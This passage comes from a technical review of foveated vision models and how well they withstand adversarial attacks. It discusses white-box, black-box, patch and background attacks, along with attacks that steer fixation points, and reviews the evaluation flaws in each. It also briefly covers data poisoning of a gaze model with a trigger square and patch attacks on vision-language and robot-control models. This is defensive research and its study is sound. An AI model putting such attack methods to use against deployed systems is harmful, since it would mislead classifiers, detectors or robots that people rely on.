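| Pixelation | 67.0% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.5% | 46.8% | 79.4% |
| Average of all 15 types | 66.9% | 75.5% | 75.4% |

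R-Warp did very well on coarse images and badly on noisy ones, as one would expect of a sampler that gets the network used to low resolution but does little to average out changes in individual pixels. Small perturbations resemble fine noise more than blur, so this weak averaging may also be why R-Warp's protection fails so early.

### A log-polar model with random glimpses

Kiritani and Ono (2020), in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, built a model that takes ten log-polar glimpses of an image. It uses recurrent networks, which carry information from one glimpse to the next. After each glimpse, one network updates the classification and another chooses where to look next. The first position is random, and each later choice is partly random. Averaging 20 runs per image gave 64.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, but the attacks targeted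 a single run.

Kiritani and Ono attacked the images both at their original size and after cropping them to 224 × 224 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They used 1,000 images for PGD, which ran for 300 steps, and 300 images for SPSA, a gradient-free attack that ran for up to 100 steps. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Attack and image size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attacks that succeeded |
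|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 224 × 224 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 88% |
| PGD, original size | 55.9% | 29.0% | 48% |
| SPSA, 224 × 224 | 52.0% | 33.7% | 35% |
| SPSA, original size | 58.7% | 53.0% | 10% |

Saccader's accuracy fell to almost zero under either attack at the same budget and the smaller image size. The log-polar model did better, but 6.2 per cent accuracy is still poor for a change of two brightness steps.

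The higher figures at the original size may be due more to a weak attack than to a robust model. A glimpse uses the same number of samples whatever the image size, so in a larger image more pixels fall between the samples, and a small change in the fixation point changes which pixels the model reads. Since that point varies at random, an attacker needs to average the gradient over many runs. Kiritani and Ono describe no such averaging. They also mention that reducing PGD's step size from 0.5/255 to 0.2/255 made it more successful, which suggests that a better-tuned attack could have been more successful still.

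### The two-stream network

Choi and colleagues dealt with the randomness directly. Their model has one stream that processes the whole image at low resolution and selects fixation points, and another that recognises the object from samples around each point. They built three versions of the recognition stream. The first receives a single 64 × 64 crop, the second two crops at different scales, and the third a 64 × 64 image blurred and sampled on the warped grid described above. For comparison, they trained a plain convolutional network and the attention model of Zoran and colleagues, the latter without the adversarial training that its earlier results had depended on.

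The test used 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories. The attacker targeted all 12 of the model's glances together, took 100 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 40 random sets of fixation points. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | PGD, 0.002 | PGD, 0.003 | PGD, 0.005 | PGD, 0.007 | SPSA, 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warped grid | 28.2% | 42.4% | 65.2% | 78.8% | 5.7% |
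| Two crops | 49.2% | 73.2% | 89.1% | 96.1% | 21.5% |
| One crop | 65.1% | 81.1% | 93.0% | 97.8% | 65.9% |
| Attention over the whole image | 94.4% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Plain network | 91.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The best white-box evidence for uneven sampling comes from a test that took the random fixation points into account, in which the warped grid resisted attack much better than a crop with the same number of samples. The 2022 preprint has nearly the same figures, although the later models had an extra stage of training on a second collection of photographs.

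The protection still holds only against small perturbations. In a separate test on 100 images in the preprint, PGD succeeded every time at a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. An adversarially trained version of the plain network was more robust than any of the foveated models. The warped grid also lowered clean accuracy to 76.6 per cent, compared with 80.8 for the plain network and 81.2 for two crops.

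Choi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the grid, but their sampler also blurs the periphery, and they did not test the blur and the grid separately. They also did not test a network that receives the whole image shrunk evenly to 64 × 64, so it's unclear how much of the lead over the plain network depends on foveation.

The SPSA column shows that tests of random models can be misleading. SPSA worked as well as PGD against the plain network, but against the warped grid at 0.007 it succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for PGD. Random fixation points probably mask the small changes in output that SPSA relies on. This could help against an attacker who can only query the model, but it also means Kiritani and Ono's SPSA figures are likely to overstate their model's robustness.

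Taking more glances made attacks on the warped-grid model less successful, both during the 12 glances the attacker had planned for and during 12 more it had not. The other models' robustness stayed the same or fell. Choi and colleagues argue that moving the fixation point of a warped grid changes the perturbation's shape, so it may stop working. Moving a crop slightly shifts the perturbation inside it without changing its shape, so a convolutional network responds to it in much the same way.

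The explanation makes sense, and it gives uneven sampling an advantage that has little to do with filtering the periphery. But the recovery during the last 12 glances depends on the attacker planning for only the first 12. An attacker who expected all 24 could include them in the calculation.

### Texture in the periphery

In 2020, Deza and Konkle left open how peripheral texture affects adversarial robustness. Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, tested this using a module that replaces peripheral content with synthesised texture. The module works on the network's internal features, not the pixels. They added it to VGG-11, a fairly small convolutional network, and trained ten copies from different random starting points. The two tasks were to recognise 20 kinds of scene from the Places dataset and 20 kinds of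 object from the Ecoset dataset.

Under PGD attacks, the module made the networks significantly more robust on scenes, most clearly at the point in training where they did best on held-out images. On objects, the gain was not statistically significant. Gant and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

One likely reason for the difference is that a scene is often recognisable from its textures and rough layout. For example, a forest is still recognisable after the module has rearranged its leaves. Recognising an object depends more on how its parts fit together, which the module scrambles wherever the object extends into the periphery. If this is right, texture pooling would be most useful for tasks where the relevant information is spread over the whole image, and less useful for the usual foveation scenario of one attended object against a background.

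The module's benefit may also come from disturbing the network's features during training, whether or not the disturbance looks like texture. For this reason, Gant and colleagues included controls that pushed the features in other directions. Texture synthesis usually starts from random noise, so an attack on such a model should average its gradients over many draws of the noise, as Choi and colleagues did over fixation points.

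### Foveated sensors in 2026

Recent work on foveated sampling mostly aims to save computation. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, object to log-polar images and warped grids because their samples are spaced differently in different directions. In the table for Choi and colleagues' grid, for example, samples at the edge are 12 pixels apart outwards and 3.5 pixels apart sideways. FOVI spaces them equally in both directions. Its sampling density follows the cortical magnification formula, with the 1.2° measured in people replaced by an adjustable constant *a*; a smaller *a* means stronger foveation. The points no longer form a rectangular grid, so an ordinary convolution cannot process them. Instead, FOVI connects each unit of the network to its nearest neighbours among the samples and fits the learned filter to their positions.

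Blauch and colleagues adapted a large pretrained vision transformer to this input. With 3,976 samples from one fixation, it scored 84.4 per cent on ImageNet and used about a third of the computation of the original model, which scored 87.1 per cent with 50,176 pixels. With a smaller transformer, FOVI scored 70.0 per cent, compared with 69.3 for uniform sampling and 64.3 for log-polar sampling. The foveation in these transformers was mild, which leaves an attacker more peripheral samples to exploit. Across a 16° field of view, their setting of a = 2.79 makes the gaps between samples about four times as wide at the edge as at the centre, compared with 15 times for Choi and colleagues.

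The main FOVI experiments measure accuracy and computation and include no adversarial attack. The same is true of *FAVE* (Mukherjee and Roy, 2026), which is more surprising because both researchers co-authored the 2024 transfer tests on GFNet and FALcon. Another program selects regions of the image, and FAVE encodes each at its original resolution, so small regions need little computation. On ImageNet objects no more than 96 pixels across, with hand-drawn boxes marking the regions, FAVE scored 50.5 per cent. A standard transformer that enlarged the same regions to 224 × 224 pixels scored 41.1 per cent and needed almost 13 times the computation.

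Mukherjee and Roy also attached FAVE to FastVLM, a vision-language model, where it raised accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 71.95 to 73.55 per cent. FastVLM still processes the whole image, and FAVE adds up to 16 close-up regions chosen by a text detector. A perturbation in the background can therefore still affect the answer. An attacker could also try to mislead the text detector so that FAVE takes close-ups of the wrong places.

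## Choosing the fixation point, and attacks on that choice

A foveated model has to choose a fixation point before it has processed the image at full resolution. If it uses the image to choose, it must rely on the periphery, which foveation is supposed to keep from influencing the answer. A peripheral perturbation that is too blurred to change the label directly might still change the next fixation point. The fixation point could land on the perturbation, which the model would then sample at full resolution, or move off the object.

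Moving the fixation point can change the classifier's input far more than the perturbation does. Let f be the fixation point for the clean image x, f′ the one for the perturbed image x + δ, and T_f the blur centred on f. The input then changes by

$$T_{f'}(x+\delta) - T_f x = T_{f'}\delta + (T_{f'} - T_f)\,x$$

The blurred perturbation, T_{f′}δ, stays within the per-pixel budget because blurring only averages neighbouring values. The budget doesn't limit (T_{f′} − T_f)x, the difference between two views of the clean image. If the fixation point moves from a cat's face to a hedge, the edges of the face may lose dozens of brightness levels of contrast, even though the attacker changed no pixel by more than four levels.

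### Preset, predicted and learned fixation points

Preset fixation points avoid the circular problem because they don't depend on the image. Shah and Raj found that preset points worked as well as predicted ones in R-Blur. But they can miss a small object near the edge of the image, and the attacker knows in advance which regions will be sharp.

Learned fixation points depend on the image. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), a model takes square patches of several sizes around a point. A small network uses what the model has seen so far to propose the next point, and the model samples the actual point from a Gaussian centred on the proposal. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) notes that in most models of this kind, the output is not differentiable with respect to the fixation points. Designers therefore often train the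 network with reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to right answers. An ordinary gradient attack also lacks this gradient, so these models can look robust merely because the attack cannot influence the fixation point.

Jonnalagadda, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FoveaTer*, take fixation points from the classifier's own attention. Convolutional layers turn a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of features. The model keeps the 3 × 3 block around the fixation point, which corresponds to 48 × 48 pixels, and averages the rest over larger squares, so that 9 sharp and 13 pooled features stand for the whole image. A transformer classifies from these 22 features and gives each an attention weight. The model places the weights back on the grid as a map C_N and updates a running total:

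$$A_N = 0.5\,A_{N-1} + C_N, \qquad f_{N+1} = \arg\max\,(A_N - R_N)$$

R_N is zero except at places the model has already looked at, where a large value discourages it from looking again. With five fixations, FoveaTer scored 76.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 81.9 per cent for the same network without pooling.

This model relied more on the periphery than on the sharp centre. When Jonnalagadda and colleagues removed the sharp features and retrained, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 72.6 per cent. Removing the pooled features lowered it to 62.9 per cent. The pooled features help with both classification and choosing where to look, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Either way, a perturbation in the periphery can act on features that the model relies on heavily. The convolutional layers also process the whole image at full resolution before any pooling, so they could turn a fine peripheral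 pattern into a feature that survives the averaging.

On ImageNet, the choice of fixation point has a modest effect on average, probably because the objects tend to be large. A single fixation at the centre gave 72.8 per cent accuracy, and one at a random position gave 69.8 per cent. An attacker who controlled the fixation point could pick the worst of the 144 possible positions for each image, so the model's accuracy against such an attacker would be at most 69.8 per cent.

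The choice of fixation point matters a great deal for about 8 per cent of images, which the model labelled correctly from at least one but no more than 18 of the 144 positions (at most one in eight). On these images, starting from the top-left corner, fixations guided by attention did about 63 per cent better than random ones. They also did better than an older model of saliency (a region's tendency to attract the gaze) and, after the first few fixations, matched DeepGaze II, a network trained on records of where people look.

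Attention was also much faster, taking 1.9 milliseconds to choose five points, compared with 603 for DeepGaze II. But the saliency models in this comparison received the whole image without foveation. A defence built that way would blur the periphery for the classifier but not for the network that selects the fixation points, so foveation would not protect that network.

A model's accuracy depends on its classifier as well as its fixation policy, so accuracy alone can be a misleading way to judge the policy. *A Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (2021) points out that a model with random glimpses can score well because it is trained only to classify. To compare the policies fairly, the paper masked everything each model had not looked at and gave the result to one common classifier. Its own learned policy then clearly outperformed the others on every dataset.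 The paper also notes that random choices can be competitive when a model doesn't yet know where the objects are. An attacker would try to mislead the model in that same situation.

### Attacks on models that predict gaze

The saliency model that Luo and colleagues used for their crops must still have found most of the objects despite perturbations aimed at the classifier, since its crops restored most of the classifiers' accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the saliency model can target it too.

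Borji, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, did this with 12 variants of five network designs. Their targeted attack makes one image's saliency map resemble another's, while their untargeted attack moves the map away from the original. They kept changes below 0.07 of the brightness range, or about 18/255, which is large by the standards of classifier attacks. The table shows the correlation between human fixations and the maps from five of the variants. A value of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a negative value means the map tends to highlight places where people did not look.

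| Saliency model | Clean image | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALICON (VGG-16, two scales) | 0.75 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| GazeGAN (two scales) | 0.81 | 0.42 | −0.36 |
| SalGAN (one scale) | 0.70 | 0.37 | −0.47 |
| pix2pix (global) | 0.77 | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| DVA (one scale) | 0.77 | 0.31 | −0.40 |

Every variant failed under both attacks, and processing the image at two scales didn't help. Some correlation remains after the targeted attack, which may be because people tend to look near the middle of any picture, so even the wrong picture's map partly matches the right one.

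The attacker needs some access to the saliency model. Perturbations made for one model reduced another's performance only slightly, even between the one-scale and two-scale versions of the same design. Partial access can be enough, though. Borji and colleagues attacked GazeGAN through its sixth layer about as well as through its output, and needed only 32 of the 1,024 feature maps in a layer. A defender who uses a published saliency model, as Shah and Raj did, may give the attacker all the access needed.

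These correlations describe the whole map, whereas a fixation point depends only on its peak, so they don't measure how often a foveated classifier would fail. The peak could stay on the object even if the map were badly distorted, or move elsewhere after a slight change if two regions had nearly equal saliency. Borji and colleagues did not connect the saliency models to a classifier.

An attacker can also hide an object from a saliency model. In an example from *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021), optimised noise made the model rate regions as unremarkable although they still stood out to a viewer. The opposite approach is to add something conspicuous. The printed patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) works in many scenes because its makers optimised it to be "extremely salient to a neural network". They meant salient to a classifier, but the same property should draw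 the fixation point in a model like FoveaTer, which uses its classifier's attention to choose where to fixate. The model would then sample the patch at full resolution.

Altering a picture can also steer people's gaze to a chosen place. *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision* (2022) describes this field, called attention retargeting. It relies on features that attract early visual attention, such as colour and orientation, so the changes generally work because viewers notice them.

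In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked gaze prediction by tampering with the training data. Their main target, GazeFormer, receives an image and an instruction such as "find the fork" and predicts the sequence of fixations a person would make. They added a white square, covering about 0.9 per cent of the image, to some training images and replaced the correct fixation sequences with searches for a knife. With 10 per cent of the training data altered, the model still found the target in 83.5 per cent of clean images, compared with 86.6 per cent for a model trained on unaltered data. When the square was present, the altered model's success rate fell by 61 per cent. The same square reduced the other model's success rate by only 0.2 per cent, so the damage came from the altered training data, not the square's appearance.

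Romero and colleagues describe this as redirecting the search, but they count any failure to find the target, whether or not the model looked at a knife. On a second dataset, the white square moved the last predicted fixation by only about 1 pixel, while a hidden character in the question moved it by 26. The attacker must control some of the training data or a model that the defender downloads, so the results are weak evidence about perturbations at test time. They are still a reason to check where a ready-made gaze model came from.

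### SAFER-AiD

A foveated defence can also try to repair the image before classifying it. *SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025, presented at WACV 2026) does this in three glimpses. It divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 squares of 56 × 56 pixels. Each glimpse keeps one square in full and keeps each pixel outside it with a probability of 6 per cent. A network with a memory combines the glimpses and fills in the missing pixels. An ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining, then labels the reconstructed image.

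The first square is random, and a second network picks each later one using the reconstruction network's memory, never choosing the same square twice. Liu and colleagues trained this second network by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's confidence as a reward when the classifier was right and as a penalty when it was wrong. The second network's information comes from the perturbed image, so the circular problem remains, although the network receives few of the peripheral pixels.

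Each glimpse gives the reconstruction network about 3,100 pixels from the sharp square and 2,800 from the periphery, so nearly half its samples are peripheral. Over three glimpses the system reads about a third of the image. Nothing smooths the image before sampling, so each sampled peripheral pixel keeps its full perturbation. Random sampling should break up fine patterns, but after three glimpses the samples outside the sharp squares are only about 2.4 pixels apart on average. That is close enough to record a wave with a period of 16 pixels, so the network could restore such a wave along with the rest of the image.

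Liu and colleagues ran white-box tests on ImageNet with 25 steps of Auto-PGD. They first tested the system with five hand-picked squares in place of the learned choices, so that gradients could pass through the rest of the system. They then tested the complete system under the same attack. The table shows accuracy at three perturbation budgets.

| Defence and classifier | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
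| R-Blur, ResNet18 | 18.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| SAFER-AiD, fixed squares, ResNet18 | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| SAFER-AiD, learned choices, ResNet18 | 28.6% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet50 | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| SAFER-AiD, fixed squares, ResNet50 | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| SAFER-AiD, learned choices, ResNet50 | 55.4% | 51.9% | 40.4% |

On its face, this is the best result for a foveated defence so far, and it beats adversarial training on the same type of network. However, the attack could not use gradients through the network that chooses the squares. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box results are therefore not a fair measure of what the learned choices contribute. They also describe the missing gradients as an inherent defence against gradient attacks, but missing gradients are a cause of gradient masking. The learned choices may add their 3 to 5 points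 only because the attack's perturbations were optimised for the wrong views.

The fixed-square results avoid that problem, but they still involve random sampling of the periphery. Choi and colleagues took the precaution of averaging gradients over random draws, but the description of this attack includes no such step. With five glimpses, a pixel outside the sharp squares has a 27 per cent chance of entering the reconstruction. If every attack step used a fresh draw, that pixel would receive a gradient in only six or seven of the 25 steps. If all steps used the same draw, most peripheral pixels would receive no gradient, and the test would then sample different pixels.

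The difference between the two classifiers is another reason for caution. At 4/255, the plain ResNet18 and ResNet50 both scored zero, but with the same defence ResNet18 reached 8.8 per cent accuracy and ResNet50 reached 40.4. If the reconstruction removed the perturbation, both should have recovered a similar share of their clean accuracy. ResNet50 may cope better with the flaws in reconstructed images, or the attack may have been less effective on the larger network. Even if the 40.4 per cent figure is accurate, it is below the weakest of the adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues checked at this budget, although those networks were larger.

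The transfer tests are a fairer test of the learned choices, because the attacker uses no gradients from the defence. Liu and colleagues used four vision transformers to perturb 2,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, and tested those images on others. One attack was the momentum variant of PGD, and the other, TGR, adjusts the gradients inside transformers so that perturbations transfer better. The undefended models had classified all the images correctly before perturbation. The table averages the published results over the four source models.

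| Attack | No defence | Random squares | Learned choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 17.2% | 28.7% | 32.9% |
| Momentum | 28.6% | 36.3% | 40.0% |

Choosing squares at random gave 67 to 73 per cent of the total gain, and learning where to look added about 4 points. This is a fair comparison because both policies used the same reconstruction network and classifiers. The gain from random squares is larger but harder to attribute to foveation, because the paper's table includes no simpler treatment, such as shrinking the image. In the transfer tests of Mukherjee and colleagues, shrinking alone restored most of a plain network's accuracy.

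Liu and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that only queries the model. Averaged over six classifiers, their defence raised accuracy from 46.7 to 56.5 per cent at 4/255 and from 32.7 to 47.9 per cent at 16/255. The attack seems to have been very weak, since the undefended classifiers kept this much accuracy, whereas in the Saccader experiments SPSA defeated an ordinary ResNet almost completely at 2/255. Liu and colleagues probably used far too few queries, and random sampling probably weakened the attack further.

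The system took about 13 hours to train on one older graphics card, works with any classifier, and hardly reduced accuracy on clean images with a ViT-Base transformer. It may be useful against perturbations made for other models. Its white-box robustness remains uncertain until someone tests it with an attack that goes through the choice of squares and averages over the sampling.

### The Foveated Dynamic Transformer

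Akkaya and colleagues' patch-selecting model, the Foveated Dynamic Transformer, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer first adds information from progressively wider neighbourhoods to the tokens, then compares two scores for each token to determine whether to process it. During training, a penalty keeps the share of selected tokens close to a chosen token budget.

This makes the choice of fixation points part of every layer, and different layers can select different places. The model's fixation points don't move over time, and it gives all locations the same combination of fine and coarse features. Akkaya and colleagues say that detail doesn't decrease with eccentricity in the model. Its results are therefore evidence about token selection more than about foveation as a filter.

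Versions with different token budgets were trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The published average covers 12 attacks and a test on random noise. The table also gives results for two of those attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps each.

| Model | Clean | Published average | Auto-PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer (DeiT-S) | 80.9% | 26.3% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
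| New model, all tokens | 84.5% | 32.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| New model, 50% token budget | 81.9% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| New model, 20% token budget | 75.4% | 45.9% | 46.7% | 16.6% |

At a 50 per cent token budget, the average is 7 points higher than the standard transformer's. But it is more than 6 points higher even when the model drops no tokens, so most of this gain comes from the wider neighbourhoods or some other change to the network. Leaving out the random-noise test lowers the averages to 22.3, 28.5, 29.7 and 44.0 per cent but hardly changes the comparison.

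Under Auto-PGD, by contrast, the version that keeps all its tokens does slightly worse than the standard transformer, and the entire gain comes from dropping tokens. This gain seems to reflect gradient masking rather than selective attention. The single-step attack had already suggested masking, and the momentum attack supports that explanation. With the same perturbation budget and number of steps, the momentum attack cut the accuracy of the 20 per cent version to 16.6 per cent, so 46.7 per cent greatly overstates that version's robustness.

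The 20 per cent version still leads the standard transformer by nearly 16 points under the momentum attack, though it loses 5.5 points in clean accuracy. Some of that lead may be real. In a few example pictures from Akkaya and colleagues, perturbations against the new model look more concentrated on the object than those against the standard transformer. They present this only as an illustration, but it would fit an attack that had adapted to the selection by perturbing the parts of the image the model still uses.

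### Attacking through the choice

An attacker can deal with the missing gradient by treating the fixation point as a random choice. Let π(f | x + δ) be the probability that the model looks at f, and L_f its loss if it does. The gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[L_f] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\delta L_f + L_f\,\nabla_\delta \log \pi(f \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

An attack that keeps the fixation points constant uses only ∇L_f, which makes each view harder to classify. The rest of the gradient makes the model more likely to fixate where its loss is already high. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula to train a fixation policy, but takes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters instead of the image. The attacker has to differentiate the probability of choosing a fixation point, but not the loss with respect to that point's position.

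Suppose a model looks at the object with probability 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.2, and at the background with probability 0.1, which gives a loss of 3. The expected loss is 0.48. A perturbation that makes the two choices equally likely raises the expected loss to 1.6 without making either view harder to classify. An attack that holds the fixation points constant would miss this perturbation.

SAFER-AiD is well suited to such an attack because its policy network already produces a probability for each square. There are only 3,360 ordered sequences of three different squares, so an attacker could sample a good share of them, but would still have to average over the random sampling of the periphery. A model that always picks the highest score, like FoveaTer, has no such probabilities, but the attacker can convert its scores into probabilities to compute the gradient.

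Few published tests give the attacker this freedom. Shah and Raj computed R-Blur's fixation points on clean images and froze them. In MGNet, the gradient through the choice of glimpses may have been too weak to use. Jonnalagadda and colleagues attacked FoveaTer with ten steps of PGD, and their accuracy curves show that it beat the version without pooling at every perturbation budget. They do not say whether the fixation points could change during the attack. Even if the model recomputed them at every step, picking the highest score gives PGD no information about how to move them, so any movement would have been accidental.

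The attack on the sequential attention model of Zoran and colleagues comes closest to an attack on the choice of fixation point. Their model weights regions instead of discarding them, so gradients pass through the attention without special treatment. Some of the resulting perturbations worked by drawing attention away from the main object. They contained large, coherent structures from the target class that a person could recognise, unlike the usual faint noise. In one example, 250 steps of PGD changed a photograph of a wallet until the model classified it as a beaver. PGD drew attention away because this lowered the loss for the wrong label, without a separate objective for doing so.

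A few examples from a model with adversarial training and soft weights show that misdirecting attention can be an efficient use of a perturbation budget, though they are too few and too indirect to establish how often this would happen to a model with a real fovea. Evaluations that freeze the fixation points may therefore hide a serious weakness. A defender can remove this weakness by using preset or random points, which no perturbation can move. The loss in accuracy seems small on ImageNet-like pictures, given the results for R-Blur and SAFER-AiD. It would probably be larger for small objects in wide scenes, where a model has the most to gain from choosing where to look.

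## Attacks confined to the background

Some attackers can change only what surrounds the object, for example by hanging a poster on the wall behind a parked car or editing the background of a photograph. Undefended models are easy to fool this way. Researchers have hardly tested foveation against such attacks, so how far it helps is much less certain.

### Why the background can change the answer

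Each unit in a neural network responds to one part of the image, its receptive field. Every layer combines neighbouring outputs from the previous layer, so receptive fields widen with depth and often span the whole image in the last layers of a deep network. A change in one corner can therefore alter the score for an object in the middle. Transformers mix distant regions sooner, because attention lets every piece of the image influence every other. Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how these models feed the features of all the image pieces into a language model together with the instruction. Any part of the scene can then affect what the robot does.

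Training encourages the network to use these connections, because objects tend to appear in typical surroundings and context makes recognition more accurate. Relying on context also causes mistakes when there is no attack. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that in about 3 per cent of an ordinary model's predictions, the model recognised the object when it was shown alone but gave the full image the same wrong label as the background.

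Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested how much a detector's use of context exposes it to attack. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. The researchers put an adversarial patch of 100 × 100 pixels in the top-left corner of photographs 416 pixels wide, covering just under 6 per cent of the image. They optimised the patch to make the detector YOLOv2 miss one category of object wherever it appeared, and used only images in which the patch did not overlap any object of that category. They attacked each version of the detector with a patch made for it. The table shows mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls with false alarms.

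| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Adversarial training on patches | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Trained on objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Trained with a penalty on influence from outside the object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Smaller receptive fields in the last layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |

Shrinking the receptive fields stopped the attack completely, which is good evidence that the patch works through them. It also lowered performance on clean images by 17 points, partly because smaller filters make the network less capable. The penalty on outside influence hardly affected clean performance and recovered about two-fifths of the performance lost to the attack. It probably did not recover more because it limits the influence of ordinary backgrounds, while an attacker can search for a background with unusually strong influence.

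Foveation leaves the receptive fields as wide as before and only reduces the detail that reaches them from the periphery.

### Faint perturbations around the object

In Luo and colleagues' masking test, the background part of a perturbation did little damage, but they had optimised that perturbation for the whole image. Attacks designed for the background do much more damage.

Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, allowed changes of up to 0.05 (about 13/255) per pixel, but only outside the object's bounding box in ImageNet. Their attack learnt which changes helped from the model's scores, without using its gradients, and was limited to 40,000 queries per image.

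| Network | Success, whole image | Success, outside the box | Average queries, whole image | Average queries, outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 100% | 90.1% | 845 | 4,275 |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 93.8% | 401 | 3,775 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 94.7% | 251 | 3,104 |

Confining the attack to the background meant it needed 5 to 12 times as many queries, but this seldom stopped it. The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The perturbation limit was about three times the usual 4/255, and Li and Chen left out images in which the background outside the box covered less than a tenth of the area. However, the attack had to use some of its queries to keep visible distortion low.

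A white-box attacker can do at least as well. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, ran PGD on the backgrounds of nine photographs and removed the correct label from Inception v3's top ten predictions every time. The network's average confidence in the correct label fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. In a picture of a hammer, the attack changed only 15.5 per cent of the pixels. The sample is very small, though, and the network had misclassified one of the images, a kite, as an umbrella before the attack.

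The larger tests used small networks and a perturbation budget of 0.3, large enough for the changes to be easy to see if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Perturbing everything except the middle of the image cut accuracy from 99.2 to 0.1 per cent on handwritten digits and from 95.2 to 59.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 network depended less on the outer part of the image.

Rothberg and colleagues also trained networks on images with perturbed backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the loss under background attack from 2.96 to 0.23, but the loss under whole-image attack fell only from 54.0 to 45.4. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the two losses to 0.52 and 2.34, respectively. A model can thus learn to ignore background perturbations and remain almost as vulnerable as before to attacks that include the object. A foveated model that relied on filtering alone would probably have the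 same weakness.

*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) seems to contradict these results. It found that attacks on one, three or five pixels were much less effective in the background than on the object. The difference is probably due to how the attacks are limited. An attacker who can change only a few pixels needs the most influential ones, which tend to lie on the object, whereas one limited only in how much each pixel changes can combine tiny effects from tens of thousands of background pixels.

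Attackers may also be able to use a larger perturbation budget in the background. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that viewers pay less attention to the background and that changing it leaves the picture's meaning intact. A foveated model tested with the same budget across the whole image may therefore face a weaker background attack than it would in practice.

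### Patches away from the object

Soon after *Adversarial Patch* introduced a printed sticker, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) introduced another form of localised, visible noise. Such attacks do not necessarily exploit context. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that a classifier gives each image a single label, so a patch that resembles a toaster strongly enough can outweigh everything else in the image.

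Detectors label each object separately and are harder to fool. According to *DPatch* (2018), the original sticker had no effect on the detector Faster R-CNN, but a 40 × 40 pixel patch optimised for detectors could make them report the patch and miss every real object. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) attributes the success of this attack and a later one to false detections on the patch itself, which lower mAP even if the detector still finds all the real objects.

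Saha and colleagues excluded such false detections, so the 20-point drop in their test came from worse detection of real objects. Covering the corner with a plain white patch or random noise left mAP unchanged. With a patch made for each image, the loss ranged from 5 points for dining tables to about 35 for trains and aeroplanes. On street scenes from the KITTI collection, a single patch optimised for each category reduced average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

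Billboards are a more realistic place for a patch. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put patches covering 4 to 8 per cent of the image on roadside billboards in 360 driving-simulator scenes. The patches lowered the mAP of the detector Mask R-CNN from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, depending on the attack. *Attack Anything* (2024) replaces everything around the objects with an optimised pattern.

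Recent work has extended patch attacks to systems that combine vision and language. The robot attack in the 2025 paper on vision-language-action models lets the attacker choose the patch's shape and location. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) claims to be the first patch attack on vision-language models. Its attacker needs only the model's answers, whereas earlier black-box attacks on these models relied on a substitute model.

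### How much of a patch gets through the blur

Suppose an attacker puts a patch 50 pixels wide in the background of a 224-pixel image, covering 5 per cent of the image. The surroundings are mid-grey, so the patch can differ from them by up to 127 brightness steps. The table shows how much of that difference remains near the middle of the patch after blurs of σ = 3 and σ = 11 pixels, the second being about the strongest that R-Blur applies. The rows for waves use the earlier formula and leave out the effect of the patch's edges.

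| Pattern in the patch | Left at σ = 3 | Left at σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| One solid colour | 127 steps | 121 steps |
| One wave across the patch (period 50 pixels) | 118 steps | 49 steps |
| Two waves (period 25 pixels) | 96 steps | 3 steps |
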